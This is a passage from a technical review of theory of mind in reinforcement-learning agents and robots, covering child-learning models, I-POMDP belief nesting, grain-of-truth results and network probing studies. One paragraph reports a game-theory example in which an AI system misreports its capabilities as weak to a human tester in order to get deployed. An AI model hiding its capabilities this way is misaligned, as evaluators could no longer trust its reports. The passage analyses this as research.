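Both models predict that a child can learn second-order reasoning just by hearing "Correct" or "Wrong", but they also differ on whether an explanation would help further. Arslan and colleagues argue that it would help the instance-based model, because that model deliberately moves up a level, but not the reinforcement-learning model, which can use only the reward. The simulations gave both models only "Correct" or "Wrong", so they did not test whether an explanation helps the instance-based model.

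*A computational cognitive modeling approach* (Arslan, 2017) reports a training study that tested the prediction on 106 five- and six-year-olds. Three groups practised on second-order stories in two sessions, while a control group heard stories that did not involve anyone's beliefs. The table shows the percentage of correct second-order answers in each group. The last test took place four months after the first.

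| Training | Children | Before | After | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with explanation | 23 | 31% | 68% | 73% |
| Feedback without explanation | 23 | 25% | 49% | 56% |
| No feedback | 26 | 33% | 55% | 68% |
| Control stories | 34 | 29% | 35% | 46% |

Children who heard explanations improved most, by 37 percentage points against 24 for those who got feedback alone. The evidence that the explanations caused this difference is weaker than it looks. *Teaching Children to Attribute Second-order False Beliefs* (Arslan, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on these two groups, compared them directly. For the chocolate-type stories, which the children had not practised, the difference in improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.062). The children who got feedback alone also heard the correct answer each time, which neither model received.

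Neither model can learn without feedback, so the group that received none is harder to explain with either model. It improved by 22 points, nearly as much as the group with feedback alone, and was ahead of that group four months later. Arslan calls the result surprising. In her thesis, the improvement over the control group was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The published version, *Accelerating the Development of Second‐Order False Belief Reasoning* (Arslan, Verbrugge and colleagues, 2018), reports significant improvement from the first test to the second in all three trained groups.

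Arslan suggests that these children learned because the experimenter asked "Why?" after each answer, which made them reflect on their reasoning. If so, some of the learning came from a process that neither model contains, and the training study can't show which model is right.

### Earlier reinforcement-learning models

Hiatt and Trafton had already used reinforcement learning to model false-belief reasoning in 2010. Their ACT-R model processes the Sally-Anne story and initially outputs the belief that is most active in its memory, usually the object's true location. Reward and punishment train it to check whether Sally knows the object was moved. A "selection parameter", which represents the growth of the child's brain, limits how often the model can choose between competing beliefs. The researchers raised it from 0.5 for a child of about two to 0.95 for a child of nearly six. The improvement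 therefore comes partly from learning and partly from a setting they changed by hand.

Three years later, Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge presented an earlier version of the instance-based model in *Modeling Developmental Transitions in Reasoning about False Beliefs of Others*. They argued that reasoning about false beliefs "cannot be explained in terms of utility learning", because answering a question is a deliberate act and utility learning is closer to implicit learning. They had therefore rejected reinforcement learning as an account of children's reasoning before they built a reinforcement-learning model to compare with their own. This may help explain why they did not start the two strategies in a different order, though it doesn't make the later comparison wrong.

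Hiatt and Trafton (2014), in *Modeling the Development of Theory of Mind*, replied that their model could also do second-order false-belief tasks. In 2015 they simulated how second-order reasoning develops, again with reinforcement learning. Arslan and colleagues acknowledge that the results matched the available data well, but object that the model relies on extra parameters and makes no specific, experimentally testable predictions. These are fair criticisms of a theory of child development, but they do not show that a reward-trained system cannot reach second order.

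### From children to robots

Arslan and colleagues advocate instance-based learning as an account of how children learn to answer second-order questions. Thellman and de Graaf mistakenly write that they advocate it for updating people's incorrect second-order mental models. Inferring a limit on robots from an account of children's learning requires further assumptions, and Arslan and colleagues' study supports few of them.

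The study shows that a learner with a second-order strategy available can come to use it through reward. It can't show whether reward alone could produce second-order reasoning, because neither model had to discover it. The reinforcement-learning model had all three strategies from the start. The instance-based model had an instruction to move up a level and rules for carrying out the new strategy. Arslan herself doubts that children have such specialised rules.

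The instance-based model has one advantage in that it can extend its own list of strategies. If a task required third-order reasoning, the instance-based model could add another level after the second-order strategy failed, whereas the reinforcement-learning model would keep choosing among its three strategies, all of which would give wrong answers. A robot that learned only to select from a fixed set of hand-written strategies would have the same limit. Most current reinforcement learning trains a neural network, which does not choose from such a list. Researchers have to test a network to find out whether its training has led it to represent other people's beliefs.

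The claim that reinforcement learning is "helpless" when it receives an explanation is true of this model because it was designed to take only a number as feedback. But a reinforcement-learning agent can also receive observations, which can include words. If someone tells a robot, "I wasn't trying to trick you, I was tidying up," a network that takes the sentence as input can learn to act differently after hearing it, even if the reward that trains it is still a single number.

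In the study, the learner misjudges someone's beliefs and a teacher gives the explanation. When a person wrongly thinks that a robot has seen through a trick, the person is the learner and the robot must explain. The robot can do this without being able to learn from explanations itself. If adults respond as the children did, its explanations should help, however engineers trained the robot.

A better argument for Thellman and de Graaf's conclusion would start from how each model stores its strategies. The instance-based model keeps its strategy in memory as a fact, which a speech system could look up and report. The reinforcement-learning model selects a strategy because its utility is higher, and stores no statement of the strategy to report. If the strategies are hand-written, an engineer can easily fix this by logging which one ran. A neural network has no named strategy to log, so finding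 out what it used is much harder.

An instance-based model can also predict what reinforcement-learning agents will do. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built an instance-based observer that watches other agents, some of which learned by reinforcement learning, search a grid for coloured objects. The observer cannot see their rewards or policies, so it stores their paths and uses them to predict which object an agent will head for in a new grid. Nguyen and Gonzalez also gave the observer a version of the Sally-Anne task, in which they tricked the agents either within their view or out of it. The test is first-order because the observer has to allow for an agent's false belief about the grid, and the reinforcement-learning agents have no beliefs about the observer.

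## What must an agent compute to hold beliefs about beliefs?

For a robot to hold a second-order belief in a POMDP, the hidden states must include what the person believes, which changes whenever the person notices something. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) shows how to do this with an interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), in which each hidden state pairs a state of the physical world with a model of the other agent.

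### From a POMDP to an I-POMDP

For an agent *i* (here the robot) that faces another agent *j* (the person), the framework has six parts:

I-POMDPᵢ = ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩

ISᵢ is the set of interactive states. A is the set of joint actions, each made up of one action by the robot and one by the person, and Tᵢ gives the probability that a joint action leads from one physical state to another. Ωᵢ is the set of observations the robot can make, Oᵢ gives their probabilities, and Rᵢ is the robot's reward. An ordinary POMDP has the same six parts, but its actions are the robot's alone and its states are usually just physical. The important change is in the states:

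ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ is the set of possible models of the person. An intentional model includes the person's belief, goals, senses and available actions, along with the assumption that the person picks the best action given all of these. A subintentional model only links what the person has observed to what they do. In the simplest one, the person acts at random.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that agents cannot directly observe or change each other's minds. The robot has to infer the person's belief from its effects, and can change it only by doing something the person notices.

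The person's belief may be partly about the robot, whose belief is partly about the person, so this definition could go on forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build their models in levels, starting from the bottom.

| Robot's level | What its belief covers | Order of its belief | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ball | First | The ball is under the red cup |
| 1 | The ball, and the person's level-0 belief | Second | The person thinks it is under the blue cup |
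| 2 | The ball, and the person's level-1 belief | Third | The person thinks that the robot thinks it is under the blue cup |

A level-0 agent is an ordinary POMDP agent, which treats other people's actions as noise in the environment. The level number equals the order of theory of mind, so the learner that Callaghan and colleagues built is a level-2 agent. They did not test a level-1 learner because it would have behaved the same as a level-0 one. Their human teacher always knows the rule being taught, so modeling the teacher's belief about it adds nothing.

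### Updating a belief about a belief

An I-POMDP agent updates its belief much as a POMDP agent does, but for pairs of a physical state *s* and a model *m*:

b′(s′, m′) = β Σ b(s, m) Pr(aⱼ | m) T(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) τ(m, aⱼ, oⱼ, m′)

The sum runs over the old states and models, the person's possible actions aⱼ and the person's possible observations oⱼ. The joint action is *a*, and β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The terms b, T and Oᵢ also appear in the POMDP update, and the other three are new. Pr(aⱼ | m) is the probability that a person with model *m* takes action aⱼ, which the robot finds by solving the person's decision problem. Oⱼ is the probability that the person observes oⱼ. τ is 1 if that observation would turn model *m* into model *m′*, and 0 otherwise. To calculate τ, the robot has to compute the person's belief update as part of its own.

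Suppose the robot sees an assistant move the ball from the blue cup to the red one while the person across the table is glancing at a phone. The robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the person missed the move and still believes the ball is under the blue cup, and a 0.3 probability that the person saw it and believes the ball is under the red cup. The robot's belief therefore has two entries, one for each possibility, both with the ball under the red cup.

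The person wants the ball and reaches for the blue cup. Someone who missed the move would do this with probability 0.9, and someone who saw it would do it by mistake with probability 0.1. The robot multiplies each entry by the matching probability:

- Missed the move: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- Saw the move: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

The total is 0.66, so the robot's belief that the person missed the move rises from 0.7 to 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.95. (In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, people with intentional models never make mistakes, so one reach would make the robot certain.)

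The new belief also improves the robot's predictions. If the phone rings before the person lifts the cup, the robot can predict that they will probably reach for the blue cup after the call. It now gives this a probability of about 0.86, up from 0.66 before the first reach.

### What a first-order model makes of the same reach

Now suppose that the robot's only hidden variable is the position of the ball. It can deal with the reach in two ways.

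The agent can treat the reach as noise that is equally likely wherever the ball is. Its belief about the ball then correctly stays the same, but it learns nothing about the person. If it expected a reach for the blue cup with probability 0.66 before, it still does afterwards.

The robot can instead treat the reach as evidence about where the ball is, since people usually reach for the cup that has it. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the ball is under the red cup, and that people reach for the right cup nine times in ten. Each reach for the blue cup then multiplies the odds on blue by nine. The robot's confidence in red falls to 92% after one reach, 55% after two and 12% after three. The robot saw where the ball went, but a mistaken person's reaches have led it to abandon a true belief. If it had been completely certain at the start, no number of reaches would have changed its belief, and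 it would again have treated them as noise.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare a noise model with a nested one in a game where two agents act simultaneously and one door hides a tiger while another hides a prize. An agent gains 10 for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 and lets it hear a growl that indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, and earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each agent therefore benefits from knowing whether the other is about to open a door.

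The level-0 agent assumes at every step that the other agent will open the left door with probability 0.1, open the right door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8. The level-1 agent starts with no idea what the other agent believes. After it listens once and hears a growl from the left and no creaking door, it predicts the same three actions for the next step with probabilities 0.009, 0.025 and 0.966. The right door is now more likely than the left because the other agent has probably heard a growl from the left too.

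The level-1 agent has a higher expected score, but only part of this advantage comes from modelling beliefs. In a one-step game, the two agents do equally well. In a two-step game, the level-1 agent does better only because it accounts for how many turns the other agent has left. Tracking the other agent's belief starts to help at three steps.

### The cost of each level

A level-0 person's belief about which of two cups holds the ball is a single number between 0 and 1. A level-1 robot needs a distribution over the infinitely many values that number could take. Rounding makes the possibilities finite, but their number still grows quickly with each level. If the person's probability for the blue cup is rounded to tenths, it has 11 possible values. With two positions for the ball, the robot then needs a distribution over 22 combinations. If the robot's probabilities are also rounded to tenths,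 it could hold any of about 44 million beliefs, and a level-2 person would need a distribution over all of them.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three "curses" that make I-POMDPs so hard to solve. The space of beliefs is enormous, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, and nesting makes both problems worse. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that, with at most M models at each level, a level-*l* agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten models per level, that would be about ten POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Even a single POMDP is very hard to solve over a fixed number of steps, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited.

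Researchers have reduced the computation in several ways. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace each distribution with a sample of possible beliefs at every level, which makes the belief space manageable but does not reduce the number of plans. Zhao (2020), in *Learning Theory of Mind for Multi-agent Planning*, has the agent learn a simple rule for how another agent's belief will change, so that it doesn't have to work through everything the other might have seen. Callaghan and colleagues keep the nested belief but never solve the I-POMDP for the best plan, which they say is the part that takes the most computation.

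The number of samples also multiplies from level to level. In *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018) simulate a chaser looking for a runner on a map of Bremen. At each step, the chaser considers K plans of its own and imagines L possible routes for the runner under each plan, so it needs K × L routes. For each route, the runner in turn imagines where the chaser will go. The nesting stops there because this innermost chaser heads for a random destination without considering the runner.

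Other researchers reduce computation further by representing less. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that level-0 agents act at random or follow a simple rule. In the less demanding of its two versions, each higher level responds as well as possible to the level below, and computation grows in proportion to the number of levels. The agent also estimates how deeply others reason. For instance, with a suitable prior, an estimate of 1 might rise to 1.4 after the agent sees an opponent play at levels 2, 2 and 1. But every agent in this framework can see the true state of the world, so nobody can be wrong about where the ball is, and the framework as it stands could not describe the person who missed the move. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents everyone's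 beliefs together as a single point in a geometric space. It avoids the exponential growth in computation that nesting causes by modelling only first-order beliefs.

An agent that models others only up to some finite level may fail to predict a more sophisticated agent. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews cases in game theory where even very deep beliefs make a difference. In the "email game", two players want to coordinate on a risky action and confirm their plans by messages that may get lost. However many confirmations arrive, the players behave differently from players who have common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Such games are unusual. In the cup game, level 1 is enough to notice that the person has missed the move, and level 2 is enough to notice that the person wrongly thinks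 the robot missed it.

### When two agents model each other

In the 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi addressed this regress by giving each player a "type", which specifies what the player wants and what the player believes about the other players' types. Because types refer to one another, a short list of them can describe an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Mertens and Zamir later built a universal space that contains every hierarchy in which each player's higher-order beliefs are consistent with their lower-order ones. *Data as Commodity* (2025) calls this space the correct general answer but "useless for computation".

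Harsanyi's approach usually assumes a common prior, meaning that all players started with the same probabilities and differ only because they have since learned different things. This assumption rules out many ordinary misunderstandings. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops it. The paper uses multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which are graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs, and lets each agent have its own idea of which diagram is correct.

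In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The human can see how capable the system is and wants to deploy it only if its report is true. But the system thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities, cannot see how capable it is, and wants to deploy it only if it is weak. It also thinks the human sees the situation the same way. Two models describe the whole tower of beliefs. In the first, which is correct, the human believes the first model and the system believes the second. In the second model, both believe the second. No common prior can produce these beliefs. The system is certain of the second model whichever is true, so the prior would have to give the first model a probability of zero, and the human could never have come to believe it.

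To predict what will happen, Foxabbott and colleagues cut off the tower of beliefs at a finite depth and work upwards. The human at the bottom expects an honest report, and so deploys the system if it reports that it is weak. The system expects to face this human, so it always reports that it is weak. The real human foresees this and deploys the system only when the report is true. With probability 0.9 the system is weak, so the human deploys it, which is a good outcome. With probability 0.1 the system is strong and hides this, and the human rejects it, which the system did not expect. The bottom of the tower has the same form as level 0 in an I-POMDP, where an agent treats everyone else's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment.

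A level-1 agent can correctly model a level-0 agent, but two level-1 agents will misjudge each other, because each considers only level-0 models of the other. Adding a level to both doesn't help, because each still models the other as one level lower than it is. Game theorists call the general version the grain of truth problem. An agent that updates its beliefs by probability theory will learn to predict another agent if it initially gives the other's actual strategy some probability, however small. The problem is to find a set of strategies that is broad enough to be interesting and also contains the best responses of agents who consider everything in the set. This is hard because an agent usually has to reason about the whole set to compute such a response, which tends to make the response more complicated than any strategy in the set.

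Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem in 1993, and others then proved a series of impossibility results. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoided these results by using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide one. (Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.) Their set of strategies contains every strategy that a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set. These strategies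 are "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce better and better approximations of them, but nobody can tell how close it has come. The result shows that two agents can consistently model each other, but it doesn't give engineers a practical way to build them.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same device for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They show that these idealised agents can predict one another consistently, and call this "infinite-order theory of mind". Each agent makes a single joint prediction about a world that contains both itself and the others, rather than stacking one belief on another. This is theory of mind in the sense of anticipating behaviour that depends on others' beliefs, but the agent may not be able to say what it thinks those beliefs are.

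### Is another person's belief just more hidden state?

The cup example suggests an objection to this machinery. What the person believes depends on what the person has seen, which is a physical fact. A designer could add the variable "the person was looking when the ball moved" to an ordinary POMDP, along with the rule that people reach for the place where they last saw the ball. The robot would start with a probability of 0.7 that the person was not looking, multiply by 0.9, normalize, and arrive at the same 0.95.

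The objection holds much more generally. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, a designer can add their past actions and observations to the hidden state, and the result is a POMDP for a single agent. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) shows that the agent often needs to track only how others affect its own part of the problem. A waiter, for example, may need to know how long the cook will take but not how the cook prepares the food. Even in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's own framework, a subintentional model can consist of the other agent's history and a rule that turns it into actions.

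So an agent can represent what the person believes without a part labelled "belief". By contrast, the level-0 agent in the tiger game averages over everything the other agent might have heard, so it predicts the same behaviour every time. An agent that keeps the other's history among its hidden states doesn't lose this information when it averages. A recurrent network could carry the same information in its memory without being told which variables to use.

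Intentional models still have two advantages. First, beliefs are more compact than histories. If a person can make any of four observations at each step, there are over a million possible histories after ten steps, but many of them leave the person with the same belief about the ball. Second, an intentional model separates what people believe from what they want. If the person now wants to avoid the ball, a robot with an intentional model can keep its estimate of the person's belief and work out a new prediction, whereas a rule that goes straight from history to action has to be learned again.

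The assumption of fixed policies causes a third difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues point out that standard model-free reinforcement learning assumes a stable environment, while other agents keep learning and may be predicting the learner in turn. In principle, a designer can treat another agent's way of learning as a fixed rule that maps histories to actions. But that rule may depend on the agent's whole past, including everything it has seen the robot do, and it is much harder to learn than a rule for where people reach for a ball.

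The form of an agent's representation also affects how it can explain its actions. A robot that tracks only whether people were looking can truthfully say, "I told you because you weren't looking when the ball moved." To say, "I told you because you thought it was under the blue cup," it must also be able to infer the person's belief from the history, which is hard if a network holds that history only as a pattern of activity.

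### What training has to supply

A network that can represent a nested belief won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Several recent theorems come close to establishing when training must produce such a representation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different multi-step goals and succeed almost as often as the best possible agent. It proves that anyone could reconstruct an approximate model of the environment just by querying such an agent about its choices. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that less capable agents also contain such a model.

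If the environment includes people, an accurate model of it must reflect that they act on what they have seen. A sufficiently general agent would then need information equivalent to people's beliefs, at least where those beliefs affect its goals. The theorems don't specify the form this information takes. They also apply only to agents that do well on a wide range of goals, whereas engineers often train a robot on just one.

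According to Richens and colleagues, the good-regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its environment must have a deterministic policy. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gives a stronger summary of the theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

A narrow task may not reward an agent for representing beliefs at all. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for lifting the cup that has the ball, and it saw the ball move, it can ignore the person completely. Based on what Lambrechts found, its network would probably do so.

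Suppose instead that the robot can tell the person where the ball is. It earns 1 if the person missed the move, loses 1 if they already knew, and gets nothing for staying silent. If it always speaks, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If it waits and speaks only when the person reaches for the blue cup, it earns 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.6. Training now rewards the robot for distinguishing people who know from people who don't, but the robot could earn the same 0.6 by following the rule "speak when someone reaches for an empty cup", which requires no memory and no estimate of what anyone believes.

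The designer could make that rule fail by having the robot decide before the person reaches. The robot would then have to remember whether the person was looking, and might learn only to track which way people's heads are turned. If people in training miss a move only by looking away, tracking heads is enough to earn the reward, but the robot would make a mistake the first time someone looked away and then heard about the move from a friend. Reward favours a more general representation only when training includes enough different ways of finding out, or failing to find out, where the ball is.

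## Do agents trained only on reward represent what others see, want or believe?

Researchers have looked inside several reward-trained networks and found that they often carry information about where another agent is heading and, in at least one case, about what it can see. The evidence does not extend to false beliefs, partly because an agent's goal shows in its movement and its line of sight in its posture, while a false belief shows only when the agent acts on outdated information.

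An agent that represents another agent's goal has a second-order belief in Thellman and de Graaf's broad sense. False beliefs are a stricter test, because an agent that tracks only the world will still be right about another agent's true beliefs.

### What others want

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat surface. The agents received more reward when every landmark had an agent close to it and lost reward when they collided, so they did best when each went to a different landmark. The agents had no memory, and each saw its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents.

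After the agents were trained, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps each. They trained a linear probe to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which landmark each of the others would end up covering. The probe was right 50–70% of the time when it used the first of the network's two hidden layers, against 33% for guessing. It was less accurate when it used the second layer or the agent's raw observations. All the information in the first layer comes from the observations, but training had made it easier for a linear probe to extract.

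The network may encode which landmark each agent is closest to rather than what each agent wants, since either would support the same predictions. The probe did better than guessing even at the first time step, when the other agents had done little or nothing to reveal where they were going. It probably relied on the layout, since an agent is likely to end up at a nearby landmark.

Matiisen and colleagues also found that agents can coordinate well without reading each other's goals. With the standard training method, each agent came to favour one landmark. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three. They then paired each agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes to its own fixed landmark. When the Sheldons left landmark 3 free for agent 3, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. When they left landmark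 2 free instead, the team did so in only 2%. An agent that could tell where its partners were going would have taken whichever landmark was free.

Matiisen and colleagues trained the agents they probed differently, shuffling their order in every episode so that none could rely on a particular partner's habits. These agents did about as well with Sheldons as with each other, so the first group's failures don't count against the probe result.

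In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied what an agent learns about a partner's abilities. They trained a recurrent network to play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. Neither the network's design nor its reward referred to the partner's speed.

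At the start of an episode, a linear probe could not read the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state. It became more accurate as the agent gained experience of the partner. When the researchers trained an agent that could not assign jobs, its hidden state contained much less information about speed, even less than that of an agent that had trained with only one partner. This fits Lambrechts's finding that recurrent networks keep the information that matters for reward. (Part of the difference may have another source. An agent that assigns jobs must also represent which job it has chosen for its partner, and since that choice depends on speed, the probe may be reading the choice.)

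The agent used what it had learned. When the researchers replaced its partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent switched the new partner to the other job. Even "blind" agents, which could not see their partners, delivered 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with varied partners, compared with 5.8 if they had trained with a single partner. Agents without memory delivered 1.08.

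### What others can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) used a task based on an experiment with chimpanzees. When a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee can both reach a piece of food, the dominant one almost always gets it. Hare and colleagues reported in 2000 that subordinates got more food by exploiting situations in which the dominant chimpanzee could not see a piece of food.

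In the computer version, a subordinate agent moves around a grid that contains one item of food and a dominant agent. The subordinate gets +1000 for eating the food if the dominant agent cannot see it, −1000 if the dominant agent can, and −0.1 for every time step. The dominant agent never acts. It faces in one direction and sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. The subordinate also has a limited field of view, so its network includes a memory.

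After 20 million training steps, the best version of the subordinate took the food in 93.38% of the trials in which the dominant agent could not see it, and avoided it in 99.3% of the trials in which the dominant agent could. Together, these figures show that the subordinate's behaviour depended closely on what the dominant agent could see. The second figure alone would not show this, because an agent that never went near the food would score 100%.

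This version saw the grid from its own viewpoint and moved relative to the direction it was facing. Three other versions, which used a fixed map, compass directions or both, did worse. Yet when Labash and colleagues trained a similar network to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food, without having to move, it learned faster with the map. It was more than 90% accurate after four passes through the data, whereas with the agent's own viewpoint it had reached only about 83% after 20. So an agent that can work out what another agent sees may still fail this task because it can't turn that information into movement.

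Labash and colleagues also trained linear probes on each layer of the network to predict whether the dominant agent could see the food. The probes succeeded in three of the four versions, and were most accurate in the middle and later layers. But in this task, the food that the dominant agent sees is always the food that loses the subordinate 1000 points. A probe therefore can't distinguish a network that represents "the dominant agent sees this" from one that represents "this food is bad". To separate the two, the researchers would need trials in which the dominant agent sees the food but the subordinate can safely eat it.

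The researchers were modest about their result. Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which is working out what someone else sees, from level 2, which is working out how it looks to them. Children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without training on them, whereas these agents needed thousands of episodes of the same task. Labash and colleagues therefore called their agents' ability "level 0" perspective taking. (These levels are unrelated to the levels of an I-POMDP.)

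### Would a rule about gaze do just as well?

The agent could solve the task with a simple geometric rule. If the dominant agent is facing north, it sees the food unless the food is further south than it is. Nothing on the grid blocks the dominant agent's view, so it sees the food exactly when the food is in front of it. Labash and colleagues acknowledged that their agents could decide from the dominant agent's orientation and the food's position, whereas the chimpanzee experiments also used obstacles.

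Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, extended this criticism to the whole field. Their main example was the perspective-taking study, which three of the four authors had worked on. They argued that reward encourages an agent to use any rule that earns reward, which may be much simpler than the rule researchers had in mind. The table gives their examples.

| Task | What theory of mind would work out | Simpler rule that might suffice |
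|---|---|---|
| Avoid food that a dominant agent sees | What the dominant agent sees | Combine its position and orientation with the food's position |
| Predict where an agent with a false belief will go | What the agent believes | Combine positions and distances |
| Cooperate or defect in a repeated game | What the other player will do | Copy the other player's last move |
| Cover three landmarks with three agents | Where the others intend to go | Use the starting layout |
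| Give hints in the card game Hanabi | What others believe about others' beliefs | Use statistical regularities in play |

Aru and colleagues showed that agents could have used these rules, but not that any did. They doubted that harder tasks would solve the problem, because even a complicated game like Hanabi has regularities that an agent can exploit.

Animal researchers have had the same argument about chimpanzees. After Hare and colleagues published their results, Povinelli and Vonk questioned whether the animals understood seeing and knowing at all, and in 2003 the two sides debated it in the same journal. A similar debate followed a 2016 study in which apes looked towards the place where someone with a false belief was about to search. Aru and colleagues add that adult humans also rely on simple rules when they are busy with something else. These people still have a theory of mind,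 so an agent's use of a simple rule in one task would not prove that it lacks one.

The objection is hard to answer because an animal can infer what a rival sees only from visible signs, such as the direction of the rival's head. A critic can always suggest that the animal responds directly to the sign, without inferring what the rival sees.

But the two accounts make different predictions about new signs. Suppose a robot has learned three signs that a person missed the ball being moved: the person was looking away, behind a curtain or asleep. It has also learned three responses: telling the person, pointing at the ball and expecting the person to reach for the wrong cup. Direct rules require nine links, one from each sign to each response. If all the signs feed into a single variable for "the person missed it", the robot needs only six links, three into the variable and three out of it.

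The experimenter can teach the robot a fourth sign, such as headphones that block the sound of a ball moving behind a screen, and reward it only for telling the person about the move. A robot with separate rules would have to learn the other two responses from scratch, so if it also starts to point and to expect a wrong reach, it probably has a shared variable. That variable might still represent something simpler than a belief, but it would be more than a rule about the person's head.

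Varied training may also make narrow rules less useful. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tasks based on the same kind of chimpanzee experiment. A small network with no special mechanism for theory of mind could be highly accurate if trained on the full variety of tasks. It still had trouble generalising, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to the tasks it had practised.

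### What others falsely believe

The best-known demonstration of a neural network predicting false beliefs is the ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). The ToMnet watches other agents move around a grid and learns to predict what they will do next by comparing its predictions with their actual behaviour. It takes no actions and receives no reward.

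The ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, for example which objects it prefers. The second summarises what the agent has done in the current episode. The third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will consume and the places it will visit.

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues let the observed agents see only the 5 × 5 squares around them. An agent had to reach a star before consuming its favourite object. When it stepped on the star, the four objects on the grid had a one-in-ten chance of swapping places. An agent that saw the swap changed its behaviour, but one that didn't see it carried on as if the objects were where it had last seen them.

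The researchers turned this into a Sally-Anne test. They made an agent walk past its favourite object, a blue square, to reach the star, then swapped the objects. The swap made the agent much less likely to turn back towards the blue square's old position, but only if the agent could see the swap. The ToMnet's input included the whole grid and every swap, yet it still predicted this pattern. It predicted a smaller difference between seen and unseen swaps than the agents showed, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect. It made similar predictions even when its training included no swaps.

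That last result shows that the ToMnet had not just memorised how agents react to swaps. It may still have learned a simpler rule than false belief, that changes far from an agent don't affect what it does next. Distance and visibility are correlated on this grid, which is why Aru and colleagues include the ToMnet in their table. But the ToMnet also trained on agents with different fields of view, and it inferred from each agent's past behaviour how far that agent could see. A rule with one fixed distance would not achieve this, although a rule with an adjustable distance would.

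In a further experiment, the ToMnet learned to predict what an agent believed about the objects' locations. To teach it this, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to use the observed agents' own reports as correct answers. They had trained those agents to report where they thought each object was as well as to earn reward. The reports came from the same memory that the agents' policy used, but the policy did not depend on them.

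The ToMnet is thus evidence that a neural network can learn to predict behaviour based on false beliefs, but not that reward alone teaches an agent to do so. The agents in the experiment that learned from reward were the ones with false beliefs about objects, and they had no need to consider other agents' beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues said an important next step would be to put a ToMnet inside an agent that has to act among others. Later researchers have explicitly trained game-playing agents to predict beliefs, so those agents do not learn from reward alone.

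### Does the policy use what a probe finds?

To test whether an agent represents another mind, Aru and colleagues recommend finding the part of its network that seems to do so and removing it. If the agent can still do the task, it was probably using a shortcut, or at least didn't need that part.

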